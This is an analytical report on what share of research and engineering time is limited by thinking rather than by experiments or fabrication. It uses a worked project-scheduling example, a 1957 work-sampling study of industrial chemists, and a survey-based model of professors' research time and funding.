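# Measuring how much of research and engineering is limited by thinking

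## What is being measured, and three ways to count it

Research and engineering projects spend calendar time partly on thinking and partly on waiting. A chemist chooses a reaction, which then runs overnight. An engineer finishes a drawing, and a machine shop takes two months to make the part. How much sooner would such a project finish if all the thinking became very fast? Evidence on this question goes back at least to the 1950s, although the people who gathered it were usually studying something else.

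*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a task, and on what timescale. Jones, an economist, expects the answer to differ by field. Extremely capable machines could multiply the rate of progress in fields where cognition makes up nearly all of the work, and he suggests pure mathematics and software design as examples. They might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly, because experiments take up a large share of the work. Jones uses these fields as illustrations and has not measured how much of the work in each is cognition.

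Work is *thought-bound* when its pace depends on how fast people or machines think, read, write, calculate or decide. It is *world-bound* when its pace depends on something outside the thinker, such as a reaction, a growing culture, a machine shop or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). The *thought-bound share* is the fraction of a project that is thought-bound. This fraction can be measured in at least three ways, and the results can differ by a factor of two for the same project.

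World-bound steps are easy to find in biology. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists cell lines that laboratories must culture, queues for sequencing machines, and mouse colonies that take many months to breed to the right genotype. It also lists grant decisions, which take 12 to 18 months, ethics approvals, and peer review. These are less clear-cut, because they involve other people's thinking. A referee's report, for example, consists of thinking, but by a stranger who may not open the manuscript for a long time. The report is world-bound for the people on the project, because it would arrive on the same day even if they thought a hundred times faster. Whether a step is world-bound therefore depends partly on whose thinking is sped up.

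Reading, writing, coding and discussion are harder to classify as thought-bound or world-bound. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, argues that people discover the gaps and contradictions in their ideas only when they carry them out. Writing and trying things are therefore part of the theorist's thinking, even though writing can look like recording thoughts that someone has already had. His rule of thumb for a software schedule gives a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. Testing includes both the computer's running time and the time the programmer spends working out why a run failed. If planning and coding count as thinking, the thought-bound share of this schedule is one half when all testing is counted as world-bound and 100% when it is all counted as thinking.

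Discussion has a similar problem. Two fast thinkers would finish a conversation sooner, but their speed would not shorten a meeting with an outside supplier or the week it takes to find an hour when six people are free. This report counts all four activities as thought-bound if the people doing them set the pace. A survey that records only "meetings" or "programming" doesn't show who or what set the pace, so anyone using it has to classify the whole category as either thought-bound or not.

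### One project, counted three ways

Suppose a team builds a device that consists of a housing and some control software. The project has five tasks.

| Task | Weeks | What sets the pace | Cannot start before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the housing | 4 | Thinking | – |
| Make the housing | 8 | The machine shop | The design is finished |
| Write the control software | 14 | Thinking | – |
| Integrate the two | 2 | Thinking | Housing and software are ready |
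| Test the device | 3 | The tests | Integration is finished |

The *effort share* is the fraction of worked hours that goes to thinking. If each task occupies one person full time, thinking takes 20 of the 31 task-weeks, or 65%. Effort shares are the easiest of the three to collect, because an observer can watch people or ask them what they are doing. However, they depend on whose hours the observer includes. If an outside firm makes the housing, the team's timesheets omit those eight weeks and the effort share rises to 20 of 23 weeks, or 87%, although the device is ready on the same date.

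*Elapsed time* is calendar time from start to finish, including waiting. The 31 task-weeks fit into 19 calendar weeks because work on the housing and the software proceeds in parallel. The housing is ready after 12 weeks and the software after 14, so the housing waits two weeks. Software, integration and testing form the *critical path*, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest possible finish date. Engineers have scheduling methods for finding this path in much larger projects, including ones where tasks have to be redone. The *critical-path share* is the fraction of elapsed time spent on thinking steps along the critical path. Here that is 16 of 19 weeks, or 84%.

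The *removable share* is the fraction of elapsed time that would disappear if thinking took no time and nothing else changed. With instant thinking, the drawings and software would be ready on the first day. The machine shop would still take eight weeks and the tests three, so the project would take 11 weeks. This removes only eight of the original 19 weeks, or 42%.

If the removable share of a project's time is *r*, removing it makes the project 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast. For a removable share of 42%, that is 1.7 times. Using the critical-path share of 84% in the same formula would have given 6.3 times.

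The prediction fails because the critical path changes when thinking gets faster. In the same five tasks, a small speedup to all the thinking at once is enough to change it.

| Speed of thinking | Housing ready (week) | Software ready (week) | Project finished (week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| 1.25 times | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| 2 times | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 times | 8.4 | 1.4 | 11.6 |
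| Instant | 8 | 0 | 11 |

If programming were 1.25 times as fast as it is now, the software would be ready at the same time as the housing. Further gains in programming speed would save no time before integration, which would have to wait for the machine shop to finish the housing. Doubling the speed of thought would save five weeks in total, compared with eight if thought were instant.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on AI tools for chip design, also notes that in real workflows a faster design tool may have no effect on elapsed time if its output was already waiting for a review or for a slot on another tool. The housing design is in that position. If it alone became instant, the housing would be ready in week 8 instead of week 12, but the project would still take 19 weeks. Wang wants evaluators to keep the timestamps and dependencies of every task, because adding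 up the running times of separate tools does not give the finishing date.

The removable share cannot exceed the critical-path share, because the world-bound tasks on the original path remain and still have to follow one another. The two are equal if the original path is still the longest after the thinking is removed, as in a project where every task waits for the one before. The effort share has no fixed relation to either. A biologist who reads papers for six weeks while a culture grows has an effort share near 100%, but if the culture determines when the project finishes, the removable share is zero.

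Some of the time that fast thinking cannot remove is limited by thinking as well as by making and testing. Fast thinking alone saves eight weeks. If making and testing became instant and people thought at their present speed, the device would take 16 weeks, a saving of three. The other eight weeks disappear only if both speed up, because during that time either the machine shop or the programmers alone would hold up the device.

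If thinking takes up only a small share of a project's time, speeding it up can save only a little, however fast it becomes. Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a research project's timeline, in which case doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. This reasoning comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain for the whole. The assumed 5% leaves out data analysis and writing, so it is lower than the hypothetical project's thought-bound share.

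### When other things do change

The removable share holds the project's plan fixed, but fast thinkers might well change the plan. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes several ways an AI could do this. It could think harder to find a quicker test that is about as reliable, run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, combine several complicated tests and untangle the data afterwards, or build equipment that does the experiments faster. In the invented project, a designer with unlimited time to think might find a housing that the shop can make in one week instead of eight. The device would then take four weeks, rather than the 11 implied by the removable share.

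This is a fair objection to treating the removable share as an upper limit on what faster thought could achieve. But a better plan often needs more than thought. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Drug design is one of six modules in its platform. To cut the time, the company built its own facility for animal experiments, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. It had to think of these steps, but it also had to pay for them and build the facility.

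Money can also move between tasks. Jones models a research team that spends a third of its fixed budget on tasks that machines do. If the machines became infinitely productive at those tasks, the speed-up formula would give 1.5 times for a share of one third. Jones gets 2.25 times under what he considers typical bottlenecks, because his team can spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks. His result concerns the rate of progress per dollar, so it does not translate directly into weeks, but it shows that an estimate can depend heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed.

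The world-bound part can also grow. Wang warns that AI agents can generate more chip designs than checking tools and engineers can inspect, and that this may reduce the number of accepted changes. Similarly, a machine shop's queue will grow if it receives ten versions of the housing instead of one.

### Rounds, and why more staff may not help

A *round* consists of choosing an experiment, running it and reading the result. *Serial depth* is the number of rounds that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the last. Twelve independent one-week experiments take one person twelve weeks and twelve people one week. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, they take twelve weeks however many people work on them.

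Brooks compares such work to pregnancy, which takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned". He writes that the number of months a project needs depends on its sequential constraints, and the number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. Even divisible work takes extra effort to coordinate. If each person's part must fit with everyone else's, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, which is six pairs for a team of four and 66 for a team of twelve.

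Serial depth depends partly on the tools available. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. They have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and adding more engineers can't eliminate the time those rounds take. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many improvements at once. Trammell applies the same reasoning to AI research, where some computations must wait for earlier ones.

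More thinkers and faster thinkers therefore have different effects. A project of ten dependent rounds, each with one week of thinking and three weeks of running the experiment, lasts 40 weeks. Hiring more people doesn't shorten it, but instant thinking would cut it to 30 weeks. A researcher who chose experiments well enough to need only six rounds would finish in 24 weeks without thinking any faster. The effort, critical-path and removable shares don't capture this last gain, which comes from better thinking.

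A chain can also consist of thoughts alone. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of work that people do with AI agents, treats the novel part of a task as serial human thinking, so extra agents speed up only the routine part. According to the paper, people can also use the extra agents to do more routine work in the same time. A team that did this would produce more with no change in elapsed time.

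### The missing statistic

No standard statistic measures the thought-bound share. A large American survey of how people spend their time can't supply one, because it doesn't record thinking at work separately. Its coding scheme, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon 2003-2025*, has separate codes for sports such as fencing and bowling, but puts nearly everything a person does at their main job under a single code, "Work, main job". The only code that names thinking is a leisure code, "Relaxing, thinking".

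Research on research has not filled the gap. Trammell says that how far research can run in parallel has "barely been studied", and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when adding agents stops helping. Jones wants economists to list the tasks in each field and compare people with machines on each one. For now, the evidence has to come from studies done for other purposes, such as managing a laboratory or scheduling a product.

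Those studies can estimate only the shares that their data support. Estimating a removable share requires a model of the whole project. A trial that gives people faster help with their thinking can test only part of that model, since nobody can reduce thinking time to zero. A critical-path share requires a record of which tasks waited for which others. An effort share requires only the hours spent on each activity. Some investigators obtained these hours from *time diaries*, in which workers record what they did in each part of the day. Others used *work sampling*, recording what people were doing at random moments and using the fraction of observations in each activity to estimate the fraction of time spent on it.

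## Chemists observed at random moments, 1957

In 1957 the Operations Research Group at Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland used work sampling to find out how roughly 1,500 American chemists spent their time. Halbert and Ackoff (1959), in *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information*, describe the method and the preliminary results, which they presented at a conference in Washington in November 1958.

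The National Science Foundation had asked the group whether operations research, the application of scientific method to running organisations, could improve how scientific information circulates. Ideally, the researchers would have compared how much extra science a given sum would produce if spent on abstracts, reviews or catalogues. They saw no way to measure scientific productivity in the time they had, so they used the time available for research as a proxy. They assumed that more time would produce more science, but not necessarily in proportion. Their aim was therefore to save scientists' time, and they first needed to know how scientists spent it.

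The resulting figures are effort shares. They cover the chemists' working hours and contain no record of when any project began or finished.

To get a stratified sample, the researchers ranked 150 metropolitan areas by number of chemists and drew ten from the ranking, with New York drawn twice. They then picked names at random from the American Chemical Society's membership list and kept those whose employers had at least five chemists. At each workplace they included all the chemists whose desks were near the person picked. This gave 45 industrial organisations, five university groups and about 25,000 observations. Four companies refused to take part. The 1959 paper analyses only the industrial chemists.

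The observers worked at the same laboratories, and most were chemists in the group they observed. Halbert and Ackoff thought fellow chemists would be unlikely to mistake a casual chat containing technical words for a scientific discussion. Case's researchers trained the observers. Once each morning and once each afternoon for nine consecutive working days, the observer walked round at a time Case had chosen and noted what each chemist was doing when first seen.

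### From sightings to shares of time

Tippett developed work sampling for industrial engineering in 1935, according to *Studying nursing activities in inpatient units*, a study of hospital nurses. The estimates of how the industrial chemists divided their time are based on about 18,000 observations.

| Activity | Examples | Lowest group (%) | Average (%) | Highest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
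| Scientific communication | Reading an article, writing a report, discussing a result | 15.7 | 33.4 | 61.4 |
| Business communication | Discussing staff, prices or deliveries | 0.8 | 10.4 | 40.0 |
| Thinking or planning alone | Designing an experiment, sitting and thinking | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.6 |
| Equipment set-up | Calibrating a meter, bending tubing | 0.0 | 6.2 | 25.9 |
| Equipment use | Titrating a solution, recording readings | 0.0 | 23.4 | 70.1 |
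| Data treatment | Calculating averages, drawing graphs | 0.0 | 6.4 | 31.6 |
| Personal and social | Coffee breaks, talking about the weather | 0.0 | 9.8 | 33.6 |
| Miscellaneous | Walking in the halls, waiting | 0.0 | 4.4 | 13.6 |

Thinking or planning alone made up 6% of the sightings, or about 1,080 of 18,000. For a share *p* of *n* independent observations, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the sightings were independent, it would be √(0.06 × 0.94/18,000), or 0.18 percentage points, and the true average would probably lie between 5.7% and 6.3%.

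That range is too narrow, because the observations are not independent. A chemist whose job is planning experiments will probably be planning on Tuesday as well as on Monday. In the extreme case, where each chemist did the same thing for all nine days, repeated visits would add no information, and the sample would be equivalent to only 1,305 observations, one for each chemist listed in an appendix. The standard error would then rise to 0.66 points, and the range would widen to between 4.7% and 7.3%.

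Chemists also do some things together, so observations of them are not fully independent. For ten of the groups, Halbert and Ackoff tested whether the 18 rounds of observations looked like random samples from a single population. Their test statistic averaged 119, compared with about 85 expected for independent observations. They attributed the excess to shared activities such as discussions, month-end reports and breaks. All these corrections are small compared with the effect of choosing which activities count as thinking.

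The lowest and highest figures in the table are less reliable than the averages. Halbert and Ackoff split each group's 18 rounds into an early and a late half, which gave 100 half-samples. The smallest groups had five chemists, so nine rounds gave at most 45 observations, and probably about 35 after absences. If every chemist spent 6% of the time thinking alone, a half-sample of 35 observations would still have an 11% chance of recording no one thinking alone, so some of the zeros are probably due to chance.

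The top figure of 25.6% probably reflects a real difference rather than chance. A small group could reach it with 10 sightings out of 39, but if the true share were 6% everywhere, the chance of at least 10 would be about 1 in 13,000. Such a result would be unlikely even among 100 half-samples. For a group of average size, about 26 chemists, nearly all half-samples would fall between 1% and 11% by chance. The difference may be between people rather than laboratories, since in a group of five, one chemist who was always planning would account for 20 percentage points.

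Some of the spread in the other rows must also come from differences in the work. The chemists were using equipment in 70% of the observations in one half-sample and in none in another, so an average over such groups may describe few of them well.

The study only weakly supports Brooks's argument that communication grows with the size of a team. Of the groups with more than 20 chemists, 15 spent an above-average share of their time on scientific communication, compared with nine of the smaller groups. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. However, these groups were people who sat near one another, and they may have been working on many separate projects.

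### Four ways to add up the same table

To estimate the share of work limited by thinking, a reader has to choose which of the eight categories to add together, because none of them measures it directly. The estimate ranges from 6% to 56%, depending on the choice.

| Activities counted as thought-bound | Share of time | Speed-up if they took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking or planning alone | 6.0% | 1.06 times |
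| The same, plus data treatment | 12.4% | 1.14 times |
| The same, plus scientific communication | 45.8% | 1.85 times |
| The same, plus business communication | 56.2% | 2.28 times |

The 6% figure is too low because the instructions to observers defined thinking very narrowly. A chemist reading a journal alone in an office counted as communicating with the author. So did a chemist at a blackboard trying to work out whether a reaction described in an article would really happen. People counted as thinking only if they were thinking about their own ideas without reading, writing to or talking to anyone.

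Data treatment also belongs with thinking. In 1957 it meant adding numbers, working out formulas and drawing graphs, and it took slightly more of the chemists' time than thinking alone did. A computer can now do much of that work in a fraction of a second.

Scientific communication took up a third of the chemists' time, so the estimate depends most on whether it counts as thought-bound. If reading, writing and discussion count whenever the people doing them set the pace, most of this third should probably be included, and 45.8% is a better estimate than 12.4%. Business communication is less clearly thought-bound, because it includes staff meetings, which would go faster if everyone thought faster, but also talk about prices and deliveries, where an outside supplier may set the pace.

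The speed-up also depends on how many people think faster. Halbert and Ackoff's breakdown of scientific communication shows that written material took 14.3% of the chemists' time, and that general discussion and other talk made up most of the remaining communication. If only one chemist thought faster, that chemist could read and write faster but would still have to listen to colleagues at their usual speed. The thought-bound share would then be about 27%, covering thinking alone, data treatment and written communication, and the speed-up would be 1.36 times.

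All these speed-ups treat a share of effort as a share of elapsed time. That is correct only if the project consists of the chemists' own activities, one after another, with no other waiting. A reaction that runs overnight adds many hours to the project without adding any observations to the table, so a speed-up of 2.28 times is probably too high for laboratory work of this kind.

The shares also exclude technicians, machinists and laboratory assistants, as the instructions required. They presumably spent most of their hours on equipment, so the effort share would be lower for a whole laboratory than for its chemists alone.

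On the other hand, the calculation lowers the estimated speed-up by keeping personal and social time, including coffee breaks, at 9.8% of the original total even after more than half of the work has disappeared. If breaks shrank in proportion to the work, the last speed-up in the table would be 2.65 times instead of 2.28.

At the Washington conference, Mortimer Taube objected to using time as a measure. According to the *Summary of Discussion*, he pointed out that scientists would have the most laboratory time if publications and information services were abolished, and asked whether science would then be productive. Halbert replied that communication was itself part of scientific productivity, and that scientists could spend any time they saved on whichever activity they thought best. Taube's objection has less force against a removable share, which assumes that chemists still do all their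 current reading and discussion, but that it takes no time.

Halbert and Ackoff looked for signs of where saved time might go. More time on one activity leaves less for the others, so they first calculated how much time each of the others would lose if they all shrank in proportion. In a group that spent 50% of its time on scientific communication instead of the average 33.4%, equipment use would fall from 23.4% to 17.6%. Groups that communicated more than average tended to use equipment even less than calculated. Perhaps chemists who talk and read less use the time for more experiments, but the groups may also have had different kinds of work to do. Halbert and Ackoff considered none of the relationships strong.

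### Thinking that observers miss

An observer watching a chemist titrate a solution can't tell whether the chemist is also planning the next experiment. The form allowed only one activity per sighting, so the observer recorded such a moment as equipment use. Bench work of both kinds took 29.6% of the time, and nobody knows how much of that time the chemists also spent thinking.

*Mapping nurses' activities in surgical hospital wards*, a more recent work-sampling study, cites advice from Pelletier and Duffield on this problem. They suggest using trained observers to avoid the biases of self-reports, but only where an observer can determine the activity fairly easily. Self-reporting can be better for staff who do mostly cognitive tasks. Research chemists do both cognitive tasks and tasks that are easy to identify by watching.

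At the conference, the statistician John Tukey complained that operations researchers watched what scientists did without asking them what they thought. Ackoff answered that observation gives much more reliable data than asking people about their own behaviour. His argument is reasonable for activities such as reading and titrating, but an observer has little evidence of silent thinking.

Some thinking at the bench does not delay a project, such as when a chemist plans the next titration while a 20-minute one runs. But a chemist who stops with a flask in hand to decide what to do next delays the work, and an observer may well record that pause as equipment use too. Missing either kind of thinking makes the effort share too low, and missing the second kind also makes the removable share too low.

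Kelley recorded bench work in much finer detail in *A Day in the Life* (2022), a study of two doctoral students in synthetic chemistry. Each student wore a head-mounted camera for three sessions of about two hours. Kelley then labelled every physical action that served a purpose in the laboratory, such as weighing a solid or closing a fume hood. These actions took up 6.5 of the 11.1 hours recorded, or 58.4%. The students often spent the remaining time walking about, watching for changes, waiting for a procedure to finish, or pausing to think.

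Kelley's rules excluded mental processes, so the other 41.6% does not measure thinking, some of which happened during the 58.4%. When the students watched parts of the recordings, they sometimes recalled decisions that the camera could not show. About 8% of the labelled time went on managing laboratory notebooks, and nearly 13% on actions meant to analyse results. One student said that good researchers perform many techniques from muscle memory, without hesitating, but must reassess when something unexpected happens, such as a colour change. Thinking may therefore delay bench work mainly when something goes wrong. Two students from one research group are too small a sample to establish how often that happens. They also chose times when they expected to be at the bench, so the percentages do not describe a whole working week.

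Workplace observers also miss thinking that happens elsewhere. If each of the 1,305 chemists had been present on all 18 rounds, the observers would have made about 23,500 sightings. They made about 18,000, so on nearly a quarter of occasions the chemist was out of the area. Halbert and Ackoff left these occasions out of the percentages, though observers counted a trip to the library as scientific communication. The study ran from July to October, and many of the missing chemists were probably on holiday, ill or travelling, but some may have been working at home.

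The study did not cover evenings or weekends. *When the Muses Strike* (2019) gives some idea of what scientists might think of at those times. In it, professional writers and physicists reported their most creative idea of each day and what they were doing when it came. About a fifth of their most significant ideas came while they were not working and their minds were wandering. That fraction does not measure how much of their thinking time fell outside work, because an idea can arrive in a moment. Surveys in which scientists report their own hours can include work at home, but they rely on the scientists' memory and judgment.

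Case's researchers soon changed how they chose when to observe. *The Use of Random Alarm Devices in Studying Scientists' Reading Behavior* (Martin, 1962) describes a device that chemists and physicists carried, which sounded at random times to signal when to make an observation. A portable alarm can sample moments when no colleague is nearby, though Martin used it to study journal reading rather than to detect thinking.

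The group's follow-up work concentrated on journals. *A study of the dissemination and use of recorded scientific information* (1960) covered what physicists and chemists read, what journals cost to publish, and whether readers understood articles less well in condensed form. *The Dissemination and Use of Recorded Scientific Information* (Martin and Ackoff, 1963) brought together two field studies of about 2,200 chemists and physicists. They added physicists to the original population and examined how an employer's characteristics affect how scientists spend their time.

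In the 1957 observations, industrial chemists spent 2.6% of their time reading articles. If they could have read every article instantly, and all their work had been sequential, they would have finished less than 3% sooner. Reading was still a sensible place for the people who ran journals and libraries to look for savings.

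## Professors' hours, and what more time would be worth

*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which American professors estimated their own working hours. These hours can include work at home, which the 1957 observations of chemists could not, but at best they give an effort share. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) combines them with the same professors' answers about hypothetical job offers to estimate how much each professor's research depends on time and how much on money. The three shares don't show how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else, and this estimate bears on that question.

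The survey team hired people to collect the e-mail address of everyone with "professor" in their title from the websites of the 158 American universities that receive the most research funding. This produced about 264,000 addresses. Between October 2022 and March 2023 the team e-mailed a random half of them, and 4,388 people, or 3.3%, completed the survey. Bertolotti and colleagues kept the 4,003 who were professors, did some research and drew a salary from their main institution.

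The 3% of people who answered the survey may be unusual. Myers and colleagues compared the salaries respondents reported with those that some universities publish. The correlation was 0.75, and about three quarters of the pairs were within 30% of each other. Respondents' grant and publication records were close to everyone else's, and their universities had 4–6% less research funding than average. The largest discrepancy was in medicine and health, which accounted for 44% of nonrespondents but only 28% of respondents. The team suspects that many medical professors spend much of their time treating patients and saw little point in a survey about research.

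The team also varied the rewards and reminders at random. Myers and Tham (2023) report in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that these raised the completion rate from 1.9% among people who got neither to about 4.5% among those who got the most of both. Bertolotti and colleagues used this variation to test whether people who needed more persuading answered differently, and found no sign of it in the answers about job offers. But none of these checks covers working hours. No public record shows how long a professor spends on research, and the busiest professors may be the least likely to fill in a survey.

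Professors first forecast how many hours a week they would work on average over the next five years, then divided that total into percentages. The team asked for a five-year average so that one unusual term would not distort the answer.

| Activity | Average hours per week | Median hours per week | Share of average week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18.5 | 17.4 | 38% |
| Fundraising | 4.5 | 2.7 | 9% |
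| Administration | 7.5 | 5.8 | 15% |
| Teaching and other work | 18.1 | 17.2 | 37% |
| All work | 48.6 | 48.0 | 100% |

The time professors expect to spend raising money differs a good deal by field. Natural scientists expected to spend 6.7 hours a week on it, engineers and mathematicians 6.1, medical researchers 4.9, people in the humanities 2.7 and social scientists 2.5. Many professors planned to do none. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) reports that the 64% who planned to do some expected to spend about seven hours a week on it and 19.5 on research.

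### What the research hours contain

The questionnaire had a single category for "research (including the supervision of others)". A chemistry professor who purifies a compound, reads a paper and tells a student what to try next would put all three in that category. Thinking could take up most of the 18.5 hours or little of them, and there is no way to separate it from bench work using the answers. The mix presumably also varies by field, since historians do no bench work.

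Fundraising is easier to classify, because it consists mainly of reading, writing and deciding what to propose. Some of it is also research. Myers cites a survey by Schneider in which scientists competing for federal grants estimated that 38% of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. For the average professor, that would add 1.7 hours a week to research. Myers also found that, among professors who expected the same amount of funding, those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research. Perhaps writing proposals gives people ideas they want to work on.

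Even a perfect record of professors' hours would reveal little about how quickly a laboratory works, because students and postdocs run many of the experiments. Suppose a professor supervises five students and postdocs, each doing 40 hours of research a week. The professor's 18.5 hours are about 8% of the laboratory's total. Those hours may still hold up the project, for example if a student can't continue before meeting the professor, but we can't tell from the survey because it didn't record when tasks were done or which tasks depended on others. It also left out staff scientists, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge.

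### Trading salary for funding or free time

Economists usually measure how much a factory depends on each input by comparing its inputs with its output, or by looking at what it pays for the inputs. Both methods are difficult to use in science because there is no agreed unit of knowledge and professors do not buy their research time at a market price. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore asked professors what they would give up to get more of an input. In the simplest case, a producer who can turn one unit of material into *a* units of output, each worth *p* dollars, would pay up to *ap* dollars for another unit of material. Researchers who know *p* can then calculate *a* from the producer's answer.

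Each professor considered up to four five-year offers from their own university and gave the lowest salary at which they would accept each one. Two of the offers provided an extra $250,000 or $1 million in guaranteed research funding in return for a lower salary. Another removed all administrative duties, also for a lower salary, and the last added 20 hours of duties a month for a higher salary.

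The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. At that rate, they would give up $20,000 of salary a year for five years to get an extra million dollars of funding. The median professor would also give up $68 to spend one hour less on administration. That is more than the roughly $56 an hour earned by someone who makes the median salary of $140,000 and works 48 hours every week of the year. Combining the two medians, an hour free of administration is worth $680 of research funding.

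Professors can spend the free hour however they like, and they may simply dislike committees, so this doesn't measure the value of an hour of research. The estimates suggest that they do dislike administrative work. For an average professor, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of administrative load reduces overall satisfaction by about 20%, while the same move in research output raises it by only a few percent.

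Myers and Tham also had the same professors compare a short grant with a longer one, to measure how much they value calendar time. On average, professors would give up only about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant for another year to spend it. A longer grant doesn't add hours to their week, and most professors expect to apply for other grants anyway.

All these answers are hypothetical, since nobody had to take a real pay cut. To check for careless answers, the team also asked what people would pay for fast home internet, which should have nothing to do with their science. Those answers were only very slightly related to the ones about job offers. This makes random carelessness less of a worry, but it doesn't show that professors would accept the same terms in a real contract.

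### The funding weight

Bertolotti and colleagues assume that a professor's research output, *Y*, follows the formula

*Y* = *a* × *B*ᵍ × *R*¹⁻ᵍ

Here *B* is research funding, *R* is research time, and *a* is how productively the professor uses them. The *funding weight*, *g*, lies between 0 and 1 and varies by professor. A 1% increase in funding raises output by about *g*%, a 1% increase in research time raises it by about (1 − *g*)%, and doubling both doubles it.

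For professors who raise funds, the weight comes from how they divide their time rather than from the salary answers. An hour of fundraising brings in money, while an hour of research adds to output directly. Professors who want to produce as much as possible should divide their time so that one more hour of either would add the same amount. If an hour of fundraising brings in *f* dollars, it raises output by a fraction *gf*/*B*. An hour of research raises it by (1 − *g*)/*R*. Setting these equal gives

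*g* = *B* / (*B* + *fR*)

The average professor in the survey expects $147,000 of funding a year, including about $94,000 from 4.5 hours of fundraising a week. Each weekly hour of fundraising brings in about $21,000 a year. At that rate, the professor's 18.5 weekly hours of research would have brought in $389,000 if spent on fundraising instead. The funding weight is therefore 147/(147 + 389), or 0.27. For a professor with no guaranteed funding, the formula simplifies to fundraising hours divided by total hours spent on fundraising and research. A weight of 0.6 then describes someone who spends three hours raising money for every two hours of research.

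About 80% of the estimated weights lie between 0.2 and 0.6. They are highest on average in chemistry and engineering, where equipment is expensive, and lowest in social sciences such as economics and political science. Most people would expect this ranking, which is some reason to trust the method. Weights also vary widely among professors in the same field.

Bertolotti and colleagues next looked for the values that professors must place on salary, output and free time for the model to predict the salaries the professors had asked for. They used these values and the hours worked to calculate each professor's productivity, *a*.

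The sizes of the weights may be wrong even if their ranking is right. The method assumes that no fundraising time counts as research. If 38% of every fundraising hour also counts as research, as Schneider's respondents estimated, the weight calculated from the averages falls from 0.27 to 0.18. Professors would then be writing proposals partly for the sake of the ideas, so their fundraising hours would be weaker evidence that they need the money. The formula also doesn't work for professors who do no fundraising, so Bertolotti and colleagues estimated those professors' weights from the weights of others with similar salaries, duties and guaranteed funding.

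Still, the formula gives a plausible estimate for modest changes. If administration disappeared and professors spent those 7.5 hours on research, their research time would rise by 40%. Output would rise by 28% with a funding weight of 0.27, and by 14% with a weight of 0.6. Something like the reverse seems to happen when professors get tenure. Myers and colleagues compared professors at different career stages and found that tenured professors spend less time on research and fundraising. Increases in administration, teaching and other duties account for about 80% of the decline over the first ten years.

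### A thousand times as much research time

Suppose a professor with a funding weight of 0.6 gets a thousand times as much research time and no more money. Output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.4, or about 16. By contrast, a project with a removable share of 40% can never become more than 1.67 times as fast. The two figures are directly comparable if output means the number of similar projects finished per year. They differ by almost a factor of ten, even though both calculations give thinking a 40% role.

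| Research time, or speed of thinking | Gain with a funding weight of 0.6 | Gain with a fixed 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.32 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 1.56 times |
| 1,000 times | 16 times | 1.67 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.67 times |

The formula and the fixed-share calculation give different results because only the formula lets time substitute for money. It implies that with a thousand times as much research time, the professor could produce as much as before on a hundredth of the funding. That may be realistic for an economist who can find a clever use for free public data instead of paying for a new survey. A chemist could also save money by choosing experiments more carefully, but probably couldn't manage on 1% of the present budget. The fixed-share calculation assumes that every project needs the same reactions, parts and tests however much thought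 goes into it.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. Bertolotti and colleagues' formula has an elasticity of 1. In the standard generalisation of that formula, an elasticity of 0.5 gives exactly the fixed-share result. With the same starting weights, a thousandfold increase in research time would multiply output by 3.8 if the elasticity were 0.75, and by 8.8 if it were 0.9. The gain has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1. The answer therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which Bertolotti and colleagues assumed. Economists have tried to estimate it for computing power and labour in AI research.

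The survey could hardly have settled whether the formula or a fixed 40% share is right. The longest working week in the model is 62 hours. If the average professor worked that long and did nothing but research, research time would be 3.3 times what it is now. With a funding weight of 0.6, the formula predicts 1.62 times the output, while a fixed 40% share predicts 1.39 times. These predictions would be hard to tell apart without a direct measure of output, and the gap between them becomes enormous only at amounts of research time that no professor has ever had. The factor of 16 is extrapolated from an assumed curve, so it should carry little weight as a forecast. But the figure of 1.67 also depends on an assumption, that the plan stays fixed.

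Extra research time also differs somewhat from faster thinking. A professor with a thousand times as many research hours could spend some of them at the bench, but thinking a thousand times as fast would not speed up physical tasks such as pipetting.

Adjusted for field and other characteristics, professors' estimates of their own productivity imply that one at the 90th percentile produces about 30 times as much from the same money and time as one at the 10th. That difference is larger than the gain the formula gives for a thousandfold increase in research time. If it were real and came from better ideas, better thinking would matter more than faster thinking. But professors are judging themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat the spread as a plausible upper bound. Professors with higher estimates publish more, but that could reflect reputation and other accumulated advantages as well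 as ability.

### Funding that pays for thinking

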